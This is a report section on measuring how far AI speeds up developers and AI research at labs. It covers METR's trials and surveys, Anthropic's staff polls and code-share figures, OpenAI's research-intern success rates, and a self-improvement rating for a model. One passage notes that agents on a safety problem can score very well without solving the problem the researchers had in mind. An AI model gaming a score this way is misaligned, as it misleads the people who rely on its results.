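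Other critics argued that large, mature projects and early-2025 models are a poor guide to programming in general. METR largely agreed. Becker and colleagues wrote that their result did not rule out AI speeding up most developers or helping outside software. They thought AI might save a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and that better models or better use of existing ones might soon speed up even the developers in the trial. The 2025 trial is therefore weak evidence about AI tools in 2026, although the gap between felt and measured speed is still a useful warning about relying on developers' own estimates.

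### The second trial and its missing tasks

METR started a second trial in August 2025 to see how the effect was changing. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, some of them from smaller and newer projects. They worked on more than 800 tasks, again with AI allowed on a random selection of them. By then more of the developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole coding task with little supervision.

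In February 2026, METR (2026) published the estimates along with a warning that they were unreliable:

- Returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. This is a coding uplift of 1.22x, with a range of 0.92x to 1.61x.
- New developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, or 1.04x with a range of 0.92x to 1.18x.

Both intervals include zero, so neither result is clear evidence of a speedup on its own. The change among the returning developers is more suggestive, since the estimate went from 19% more time in the first trial to 18% less. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) wrongly describes their result as essentially unchanged.

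The new developers' estimated gain is lower than the returning group's, which is a little puzzling, because people from a more varied set of projects should have gained more if large, old codebases caused the original slowdown. The intervals overlap so much that the difference may be chance, and the two groups may also have left out different developers and tasks.

The main problem with the second trial is that it left out some developers and tasks. More developers were now unwilling to do half of their work without AI, so some of the keenest AI users never took part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

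Suppose, for example, that a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and two 20-hour tasks that AI cuts to two hours each. The whole list would take her 56 hours by hand and 20 hours with AI, so AI makes her 2.8 times as fast. If she submits only the eight short tasks, the trial will show no speedup.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup for these developers. It also thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more. The selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but the missing developers may be those who would benefit most from AI.

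Lower pay probably made this worse, since METR had cut the rate from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were mostly long, the average time for tasks done without AI would be too low, which would again hide part of the speedup.

Working time was becoming harder to define. Developers often started on something else while an agent was running, or ran several agents at once. If an agent takes an hour and the developer spends 50 minutes of it on another job, it's unclear how much time to record. Some developers also produced different work with AI, such as more tests or documentation. METR couldn't assume that these problems made AI look less useful than it was.

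METR is considering several changes, none of which solves everything. Shorter trials with better pay might persuade people to work without AI for a while. Researchers could also set the tasks themselves, which would stop developers from withholding tasks but make the work less realistic. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would help with task selection, but it would deter even more of the keen AI users, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also mentions an alternative to trials, automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

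There appears to be no published randomized trial of developers using models released in 2026. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) says the productivity studies it reviews tested code-completion and conversational tools, not agents. METR's first trial is a partial exception, since developers used Cursor's agent on 55% of the AI-allowed tasks, but that agent was much weaker than today's.

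Other researchers have studied AI tools as companies introduced them. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), for instance, is about Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and a Copilot agent in early 2026. A rollout can include many more people than a trial, but unless the company chooses at random who gets the tools, the early users may differ from their colleagues in skill or enthusiasm.

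### From single tasks to a lab's research

METR's trials measured how AI changed the time developers took to complete small, well-defined programming tasks. These tasks are one part of lab automation, and the result might differ inside an AI company. Lab researchers write a lot of code for a single experiment and then discard it. AI may save more time on this code because documentation and style matter less than in a big open-source project. But lab engineers also maintain large systems that they know very well, and AI slowed developers down in roughly that situation in 2025.

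The developers also left most of their other work out of the first trial, including design discussions and reviews of other people's code. If AI writes more code for colleagues to review, each developer may save time while the team gains little. The team could also gain more than the time its developers save, because when code is quick to write, it can run checks and build tools that it would never have made by hand.

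The earlier illustration assumed that coding is 40% of the job and that labour has a weight of one half in progress. On those rough assumptions, the returning developers' coding uplift of 1.22x would speed up the whole job by a factor of 1.08 and give a progress multiplier of about 1.04. Even the top of their interval, 1.61x, would give a multiplier of only about 1.09. The AI 2027 scenario had a progress multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026.

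That comparison seems to count against the scenario, but it isn't conclusive. Under the same assumptions, the multiplier would reach only about 1.3 even if coding took no time. For it to reach 1.5, AI would also have to help with choosing and interpreting experiments, or people would have to reorganise their research around code that is quick to produce. A trial of two-hour programming tasks can't measure either kind of gain.

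Measuring the progress multiplier with a randomized trial would require whole research teams to work without AI for months while similar teams kept using it. METR struggled to find individual developers who would give up AI on half of their tasks, and a company competing to build the next model would lose far more by giving it up.

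## What developers and lab staff say about their own speed

Without such a trial, much of the evidence about speed inside the labs is staff estimates, and most of the published ones come from Anthropic. In August 2025, its staff thought AI made them about 1.5 times as productive. By October 2026, users of its newest internal model estimated about 12 times. At face value, that is ahead of the schedule Greenblatt worked out for powerful AI by March 2027, in which engineers work about five times as fast in September 2026.

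### Anthropic's survey of August 2025

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them at length. Its best models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The main question in the *Claude at Work Survey* was "How does Claude currently affect your productivity?" Staff chose from eight answers, from getting less done than before to getting over 100% more done in the same time, mostly in steps of 20 percentage points. They also answered the same question about their work twelve months earlier.

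On average, the respondents reported getting 50% more done, up from 20% a year earlier. They used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28%. The 50% figure is inexact because the top answer had no upper limit and 14% of the respondents chose it. If those people had tripled their output instead of doubling it, the average gain would be 14 points higher.

Most of the reported gain came from doing more work, while the time spent on each kind of task fell only slightly. Some people spent more time on a task with Claude, usually because they had to clean up or understand its code. Staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without it. This included data dashboards, extra tests and documentation, and small repairs that had never been worth the time.

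Those answers allow a rough estimate of how much of the gain was new work. If Claude was involved in 59% of the work and 27% of that was new, then about 16% of everything the staff did would not have happened without it. If total output was 1.5 times the old level, new work made up about 0.24 of that 1.5, and work they would have done anyway made up the other 1.26. This treats both percentages as shares of output, though staff may have been thinking of their time. The new work may well be useful, but on average it was probably less urgent than the work people were already doing by hand.

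In the interviews, people said they gave Claude tasks that were easy to check, low-stakes or boring, and kept most design and strategy for themselves. More than half said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work. Anthropic suggested that choosing tasks this way might explain why its staff reported gains even though AI had slowed down the developers in METR's first trial. That may be part of the reason, but METR's developers were also free to work without AI on any task, and AI still slowed them down.

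Anthropic disclosed the survey's weaknesses. Responses were not anonymous (the first item on the form was the respondent's name), and all respondents worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. About half responded to posts in company Slack channels. The rest were among 207 people the researchers messaged directly, 31% of whom replied. People with strong feelings about Claude may have been more likely to answer, and respondents gave the figures for a year earlier from memory.

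### The surveys for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

Anthropic included a staff survey in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, a November 2025 document about the model's abilities and safety tests. Fewer than 20 people took part, and they were heavy users of Claude. Their median estimate was that it made them twice as productive. The mean was above three times, so a few people must have given very high answers.

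In February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 people about the productivity gain from Claude Opus 4.6. Their estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%, according to the system card as quoted in *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2026). Those gains are equivalent to multiples of 1.3x to 8x, with a mean of about 2.5x and a median of 2x. If only one person gave the top estimate, excluding it would lower the mean gain to about 115%.

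The median therefore stayed the same from one model to the next, and the mean fell. With so few people, the mean depends heavily on who happens to answer, so its fall doesn't establish that the newer model helped less.

Anthropic also used the Opus 4.6 survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that the model was not close to automating AI research. The argument rested mainly on the survey because the model had already reached the ceiling of most of the automated tests. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

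METR concluded in its May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the survey was little evidence either way. The lowest answer was "unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would all have chosen it, but Anthropic was trying to show that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

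The reviewers also thought the framing might have influenced the answers. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stronger protections. Staff read at the start that their answers were a main input to deciding whether the model had reached that level. The table with the crucial question covered capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

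Five of the sixteen nevertheless gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted them individually and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

METR had significant concerns about the coarse answers and about people's ability to judge AI's effect on their work, and minor concerns about the small sample and the framing. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, but only because of other evidence, such as METR's own tests and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a field of research.

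Only some of this criticism applies to the productivity figures. Only the question about replacing a researcher had coarse answers. If the framing and the follow-up messages had any effect, they probably led staff to understate what the model could do, whereas the usual worry is that people overstate their own speed. The small sample and the doubts about people's judgement affect both questions. METR based those doubts on its first trial, in which developers felt faster with AI but worked more slowly.

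### The 4x claim for Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, Anthropic reported another internal survey in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which was not then available to the public. The average was about 4x, and METR describes the source as a Slack poll of 130 people, a much larger group than the previous two. The average was a geometric mean, which is less sensitive to a few huge answers than an ordinary mean. The rise from 2.5x for Opus 4.6 is therefore probably a little larger than it looks, although the two groups were also different.

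Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, complained that outsiders could not tell what the 4x meant. He listed several things that people might have in mind:

- Suppose the staff had no AI but did everything faster, including meetings and thinking. How much faster would they have to be for the company to be equally productive?
- Suppose the staff had no AI but there were more of them. How many times as many would the company need?
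- How much longer would last week's work have taken without AI?
- What share of the work does AI do, for example as a share of the lines of code?

The answers can differ widely. Last week's work includes tasks that people took on only because AI made them quick, so someone could honestly answer 4x to the third question and much less to the first. Making everyone four times as fast also helps much more than hiring four times as many people, because more people have to coordinate and can't speed up work that has to happen in sequence.

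Greenblatt preferred the first measure. His best guess was that Mythos Preview made Anthropic's staff 1.55 times as fast by that measure, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. He had little confidence in the exact figures, but he thought reasonably informed employees who had thought about the question in some detail would put the speedup closer to 1.5x than 4x. His estimate was a judgement rather than a measurement, so it doesn't show that the poll was wrong.

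Greenblatt said that if he came to believe the 4x figure, his median forecast for the Automated Coder (AC) would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away. This would be mainly because he had learned that AI was already more capable than he had thought, and less because he expected it to speed up later research.

Greenblatt converted labour into progress using the simple formula described earlier, with a weight of 0.55 for labour. With the same computing power, 4x labour multiplies research progress by 4^0.55 ≈ 2.15. He attributes about two thirds of AI progress to research and one third to larger training runs, which the staff's speed doesn't affect. Overall progress would therefore be about (2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3, or roughly 1.75 times as fast as without AI.

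With Greenblatt's own estimate of a 1.55x speedup, the same formula gives a progress multiplier of about 1.27 and overall progress of about 1.18x. *AI 2027* forecast a multiplier of 1.5 for early 2026, so Anthropic was behind the scenario that spring if Greenblatt was right, but well ahead of it if the staff really were four times as fast. The result also depends on the weight given to labour, for which Greenblatt considered values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Across that range, a 4x labour speedup gives a multiplier of 1.5 to 2.6.

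An estimate from inside the company gives some support to a lower figure. In a February 2026 podcast interview, Dario Amodei estimated that coding models were giving a total speed-up of perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. If he meant overall progress, Greenblatt's formula implies that staff were working about 1.45 to 1.6 times as fast, below the median answer of 2x in that month's survey.

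Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, started instead from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had made individual researchers more than twice as productive. His conclusion assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him. If he is right, 1.55x is too low for the second quarter of 2026, but his result doesn't confirm 4x.

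### Speed and value in METR's survey

METR tried to separate two of these meanings in a survey it published in May 2026. Of the 349 technical workers who answered between February and April, more than a third were academics or PhD students. The rest included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. To measure speed, METR asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. The median answer was 3x.

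Three other questions were about the value of their work. In one, people estimated how many months they would have needed without AI "to deliver equally valuable work to that which you delivered last month". In another, they imagined their team replacing them with copies of themselves who had the same skills and knowledge but no AI, and estimated how many copies the team would need. In the third, they estimated what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The medians for the three questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

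METR gives an example of how speed and value come apart. An academic spends 10% of her week building a website with AI that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. AI doesn't help with the other 90%. Her week's work would have taken

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks

without AI, so she can truthfully report a 3.9x speed-up. But suppose the website is worth only as much to her as the research she could have done in the same hours. Then AI has added nothing to the value of her week. If it is worth twice as much as that research, the gain in value is 10%.

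A question about speed can also miss some benefits. If AI lets a researcher do an important analysis that she couldn't have done without it, you can't sensibly say how much faster she did it. But METR expects speed to overstate value overall, and was surprised that the gap between the speed and value answers wasn't larger.

The value questions are closer to what matters for research, but people find them hard to answer. METR worded the question about months and the one about fractions so that the answers would roughly agree, but they clearly didn't. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It inspected published work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others made claims that seemed doubtful given what AI agents could do. A fifth did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount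 of work, though METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. METR had too little information to judge the last two.

The sample was not representative. Many participants came through METR's professional networks, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have adjusted their answers because they knew about the first trial, either by the right amount or by too much. AI may also help less with the work they do. METR leans weakly towards thinking that its staff's answers were closer to the truth than the others'.

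As a check on these answers, METR also asked participants what they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median was 29% of that month's salary, which is broadly consistent with a large gain. METR considers this weak evidence because employers get most of the benefit of higher productivity, and because it had to rely on Claude's estimates of participants' salaries.

### The Slack polls of autumn 2026

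Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures later in the year, some of which METR collected while examining the company's research between August and October. According to The Indian Express, employees using the most capable internal model reported in informal Slack polls and interviews being on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes the result as "up to" 12 times, which would make it a maximum rather than an average. Neither account gives the exact question or says how many people answered.

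Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and partly because a gain for one employee is not the same as one for the whole company. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR as calling the staff's reports of dramatic gains "challenging to interpret". After METR's report came out, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

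METR's own estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, far below the poll's 12x. Both figures can be right, because the poll was about one person's productivity and METR's estimate was about how fast the models were improving.

### From 12x for one person to overall progress

An engineer can truthfully report a 12x speedup even when overall progress speeds up by much less. In an example with invented numbers, she spent half of each week writing code before AI and the other half on everything else. AI now makes her 23 times as fast at writing code but doesn't help with the rest. If she still divides her week equally, she produces code that would have taken 11.5 weeks by hand, plus half a week of other work. All of this would have taken her 12 weeks without AI, so she reports 12x.

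Her choice of tasks accounts for most of that number. If she did only her old list of tasks, the coding would take 0.5/23 of a week and the rest would still take half a week, so she would finish in about 0.52 weeks, or 1.9 times as fast. The figure reaches 12x only because she fills the saved time with more of the work that AI does best.

The extra code is usually worth less. When code took a long time to write, she wrote the most useful code first, so the additional 11 weeks' worth will include many convenient tools and long-shot experiments. If each extra week's worth of code is a tenth as valuable as a week of her old work, her output is worth 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2.1 times what it was before AI.

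The effect shrinks further because experiments take as long to run as before and extra ones need extra chips. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic's pre-training team was already using Claude Code largely to build new features, which in many cases meant running extra experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 2.1x gain in labour gives a progress multiplier of about 1.5. Because training runs grow no faster than before, overall progress is about 1.3 times as fast.

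The result depends heavily on how much the extra code is worth. Each calculation in the table starts from the same answer of 12x and treats the gain in value as if the whole staff had become that much faster.

| Value of the extra code compared with her old work | Gain in the value of her work | Progress multiplier | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1x | 1.5x | 1.3x |
| 30% | 4.3x | 2.2x | 1.8x |
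| 100% | 12x | 3.9x | 2.9x |

*AI 2027* implied a progress multiplier of 1.9 for the end of 2026, which is well inside this range. The Slack polls therefore can't show whether Anthropic is ahead of or behind the scenario, even if every voter answered honestly and accurately.

Other effects could move the result in either direction. The people using the newest internal model may be the keenest AI users at the company, so the average employee may gain less. A team also has to wait for its slowest step, such as reviewing code or deciding what to try next, so speeding up the other steps further doesn't help much. But a company can move people to the slow steps, and the engineer in the example could spend less of her week on code and more on work that AI can't yet do. These adjustments take time, so an early poll might miss some of the benefit to the company.

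### How much the trend can show

METR still thinks surveys are worth running. They are cheap, easy to repeat and easy to run inside an AI company, and they can cover models that outsiders have never used. They can also cover things that no trial or benchmark measures, such as which tasks people no longer do themselves. METR has urged AI companies to run better surveys.

The best argument for taking the answers seriously is that a constant bias would leave the trend visible. If everyone at Anthropic reported three times their true gain, a rise in the reports from 6x to 12x would still mean that the true gain had doubled, from 2x to 4x. A company could use such a survey as an early warning without knowing the size of the bias.

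The bias may not stay constant, however. If AI becomes twice as fast at coding, the engineer in the example writes code 46 times as fast as by hand and reports a gain of 23.5x, about twice her previous answer. But her speed on her old list of tasks rises only from 1.92x to 1.96x. If the extra code is still worth a tenth as much, the value of her work, which is the gain that matters for research, rises by only about 55%, from 2.1x to 3.25x.

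Anthropic's figures are also hard to compare because the people surveyed and the method kept changing. The company began with a broad group of staff and a form with fixed answers, then turned to small groups, then to a large Slack poll, and the autumn figure is for users of one model. Those changes could explain part of the rise from 1.5x to 12x. They seem unlikely to explain all of it, since the models improved a lot over the same period and staff reported twice as large a gain with the newest model as they had with Mythos 5 a few months before.

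METR's survey has a more consistent series, with the same wording for each year. The median participant estimated a gain in value of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. The 2025 figure relies on memory and the 2027 figure is a guess, but METR wants to survey the same people again and compare their forecasts with their later reports. It also recommends asking managers and productivity researchers, who may judge a team's output more soberly than its members do. For its question about giving up salary, METR suggests a stricter version in which some participants actually lose their AI tools for a month.

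## Records of the work AI does inside the labs

Anthropic and OpenAI also count what their staff and models produce, such as lines of code, experiments and finished tasks. These records don't depend on people's impressions of their own speed, but someone still has to decide what a line of code is worth and whether a task succeeded. The company that built the model usually counts the output, and in several cases the model itself grades the work.

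### The share of code that Claude writes

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits.

The 80% is a share of the lines that staff accepted into production code. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and because the rest includes code that ordinary software generates. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

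A rough check suggests that Anthropic is right to call its figure conservative. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote only 80% of that, the other 20% would be 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 times the engineer's entire daily output in 2024. Engineers who now mostly direct Claude and review its code are unlikely to be writing more themselves than before, so much of that 20% is probably also Claude's work or automatically generated code.

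In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest, and essentially all code by March 2026. Greenblatt had already judged that the first part did not come true on time. Two months after the second deadline, Anthropic could attribute only a little over 80% of its merged code to Claude. On the leaders' broader count the company had passed 90%, which is close to essentially all but still short of it. These figures cover only Anthropic, where people had early access to Claude and strong reasons to use it. Amodei was therefore nearly right about his own company on a generous count, but the figures don't support a claim about code in general.

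The amount of code each person produces says more about speed than Claude's share of it does, though it has problems of its own.

### From eight times the code to a researcher's speed

At Anthropic, the amount of code merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 and rose faster in 2026. Anthropic calls the resulting eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The METR researcher who concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' productivity used a standard economic model to estimate the size of the overstatement.

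He wanted to estimate researcher uplift, the same whole-job speedup that Greenblatt preferred as a measure. The simplest version of his model treats research as a product of code and all other work:

research output = code^a × other work^(1 − a)

Here a is the share of working time that went into coding before AI. If a was one half and the amount of other work hasn't changed, eight times the code gives 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times the research. The result is far below eight because each extra line of code adds less than the one before.

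This version makes a particular assumption about how well code can replace other work. A researcher might run ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about one, in which case code replaces thinking fairly well. If someone has to think carefully about each result, it replaces thinking badly. A more general formula allows for both cases:

U = [a × u^(σ − 1) + (1 − a)]^(1/(σ − 1))

U is researcher uplift, u is coding uplift, and σ measures how easily code replaces other work. As σ approaches 1, the formula turns into the simple version. Outsiders can't observe u or σ, but the amount of code limits which combinations are possible, because

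rise in code output = u × (share of time spent coding now ÷ share before).

If researchers choose their tasks so as to get the most research done, an eightfold rise leaves these possibilities, again starting from half of their time spent coding:

| How well code replaces other work | Coding uplift | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly (σ = 0.5) | 23x | 17% | 2.7x |
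| Moderately (σ = 1) | 8x | 50% | 2.8x |
| Well (σ = 2) | 4.8x | 83% | 2.9x |

Researcher uplift hardly changes from row to row. If extra code is of little use, people spend less time on it, so they must have become extremely fast to produce eight times as much. If extra code is very useful, they spend most of their time on it, and a smaller gain in speed is enough. This argument removes the need to guess σ.

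The estimate is much more sensitive to a, the share of time that coding took before AI. In the simple version, a share of 40% gives an uplift of 2.3x and a share of 30% gives 1.9x. If the share was below a third, the estimate no longer supports the conclusion that researchers became more than twice as productive. The METR researcher used one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he said he was substantially uncertain about it.

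Another weak point is the assumption that a line of code does as much as it used to. In METR's first randomized trial, ten developers completed tasks with and without AI, and they wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task when they used it. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to about 4.4 times, and researcher uplift to about 2.1x. However, verbosity probably can't explain most of the growth in 2026. Code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times a quarter later, and the models are unlikely to have become twice as verbose in three months.

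Some of the new code may also be barely useful. The formula already counts each additional piece of code for less, so subtracting the useless code again risks double-counting. But the formula assumes that people divide their time sensibly. Researchers may write more code than is good for their research, because working with an agent can be more fun than working alone and managers can easily see how much code someone has merged. Anthropic's engineers also write code for its products, which can bring in customers without making the next model arrive sooner.

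Suppose AI-written code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of the useful-looking code contributes nothing. The eightfold rise becomes 8/(1.5 × 2) ≈ 2.7 times, and researcher uplift is only about 1.6x, close to Greenblatt's guess for that spring. The estimate also falls if AI speeds up throwaway scripts much more than the delicate code behind a large training run. On the other hand, the calculation counts only AI's help with code, and AI clearly helps with other things.

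With Greenblatt's labour weight, uplifts of 1.6x to 2.8x give a progress multiplier of about 1.3 to 1.8, so neither the code count nor the staff poll can show whether Anthropic was ahead of *AI 2027* that spring. Better data on what the new code does would narrow the range more than another count of lines would.

### The training-code task

Anthropic also tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

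The 52-fold speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Anthropic's engineers have already removed much of the waste from the code they use for large models, so the company could not train a real model 52 times as fast with this skill. Comparing two Claude models on the same task is more useful, and it shows a very large improvement in eleven months.

The task suits AI unusually well because the goal never changes and a computer can check every attempt. Claude can alter the code, run it, time it and keep whatever works. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) explains that an AI with a good set of tests can go on improving its work for a very long time, and that a bad decision does little harm because the next test exposes it. AI companies can also train models on tasks of this kind far more easily than on tasks that need a human judge.

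In March 2026, Redwood Research estimated that AI's 50% time horizon was around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's tasks. On tasks picked at random from an AI company's internal work, the horizon appeared to be two or three times shorter than on METR's. Together, these guesses imply that the horizon is 40 to 60 times longer on the first kind of task than on ordinary work at a lab.

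Only a modest part of AI research fits the ideal, such as quickly writing code for a precisely specified experiment or building a tool whose output anyone can check. Most research at the labs needs either expensive runs to test an idea or judgement to come up with the idea and interpret the results. When Redwood Research set an AI to improve something that people had already optimised well, it made about as much progress as a strong professional would in somewhere between a few days and a little over a week. The AI spent most of its effort on small adjustments and was poor at deciding which ideas to pursue.

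The skill is still important. As far as Redwood Research can tell, a lot of AI progress comes from fairly uninteresting work, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste would still speed up a lab considerably. Anthropic similarly argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, are years apart, and that in between researchers mostly scale something up, find out what breaks and fix it.

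### Experiments and judgement

A larger project at Anthropic shows how far AI can get when people supply a score. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an AI safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

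The agents designed every experiment themselves, which goes well beyond making code run faster. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and a method can score very well without solving the problem the researchers had in mind. The agents' result also did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

To test judgement more directly, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions from January to March 2026 when a researcher had taken a poor direction. It gave several Claude models only the work up to that point and had each suggest a next step. Another Claude, given the outcome of the session, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

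Those percentages don't reflect typical human choices, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had made mistakes. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. In spring 2026, Mythos Preview could catch many of a good researcher's bad decisions but was much less likely to improve on good ones.

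Anthropic later published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models rated the work, so lenient ratings could overstate the share. Claude's contribution to progress may also be smaller than its share of the work, because people are likely to hand over the clearest tasks first. Still, such a large rise in six months is hard to explain by lenient ratings alone, unless the ratings became much more lenient during that time.

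### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines such an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

This definition is easy to meet. It sets no minimum success rate, lets people define the tasks, and doesn't limit how much they help. An AI that finishes one in five multi-day tasks, with a researcher correcting it along the way, could arguably qualify.

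OpenAI used an AI classifier to review its researchers' sessions with AI agents, estimate how long each task would have taken a person and judge whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. Tasks lasting several days probably needed even more help.

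Human interns need supervision too, so the interventions don't refute the claim. OpenAI met its goal by its own definition and measurements, but an outside grader would struggle to say what result in September would have counted as failure. The goal of a fully automated researcher by March 2028 will need a stricter test.

The classifier leaves out tasks whose outcome it can't determine. Agents tend to do badly on tasks whose results are hard to judge, so if the omitted tasks are mostly of this kind, the published success rates are too high.

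### OpenAI's figures for October

OpenAI updated its numbers in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). This time it reported how often agents finished a task on their own:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives success rates for broader categories from August to October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

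OpenAI warned that the choice of tasks may explain part of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For example, if researchers gave agents equal numbers of monitoring tasks and of coding tasks for running finished models, the agents would succeed on 52% of them at the rates above. If monitoring grew to four fifths of the tasks, their overall success rate would rise to 68% even if they hadn't improved at anything. Monitoring was one of the uses that grew noticeably between January and August.

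Researchers may also do the opposite and give better agents harder problems, which would hide real improvement. Without success rates on a fixed set of tasks, it's hard to tell which effect is bigger. Changes in the mix of tasks probably don't explain the whole doubling, since OpenAI's models also improved on fixed tests during those months.

Use of agents rose even faster than their success. The median researcher's daily use would have cost more than $600 at public prices in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. For the top tenth of users, the figure reached $23,000 a day. These amounts measure how much computing the agents used, not how useful their work was, and OpenAI doesn't pay the public price for its own models.

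A survey in the November report gives a better idea of how valuable the agents were. OpenAI asked its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. A separate question about the team's computing power had a median answer of 30%.

Those answers allow a rough estimate of the progress multiplier. If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as well as the full team without agents, then adding agents is equivalent to having 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7 times as many people. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour, that gives a multiplier of about 1.3. The answer about computing power, with the remaining weight of 0.45, gives about 1.2. Both are well below the 1.9 that *AI 2027* implied for the end of 2026.

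This calculation infers a lot from a hypothetical question. Staff may have assumed that they would still have older agents, in which case their answers understate AI's value. People who have organised their work around agents would also struggle more without them than people who never had them, which raises the answers. Still, the staff had to weigh AI against things they badly want, and the result is far lower than the multiples that Anthropic's staff gave in Slack polls.

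### The self-improvement rating of GPT-6.2 Astra

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The company rated Astra "High" for AI self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which capabilities need stronger safeguards. Astra is the first model with that rating that OpenAI has released publicly. Sol did not reach the threshold, and neither did any of the three models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July.

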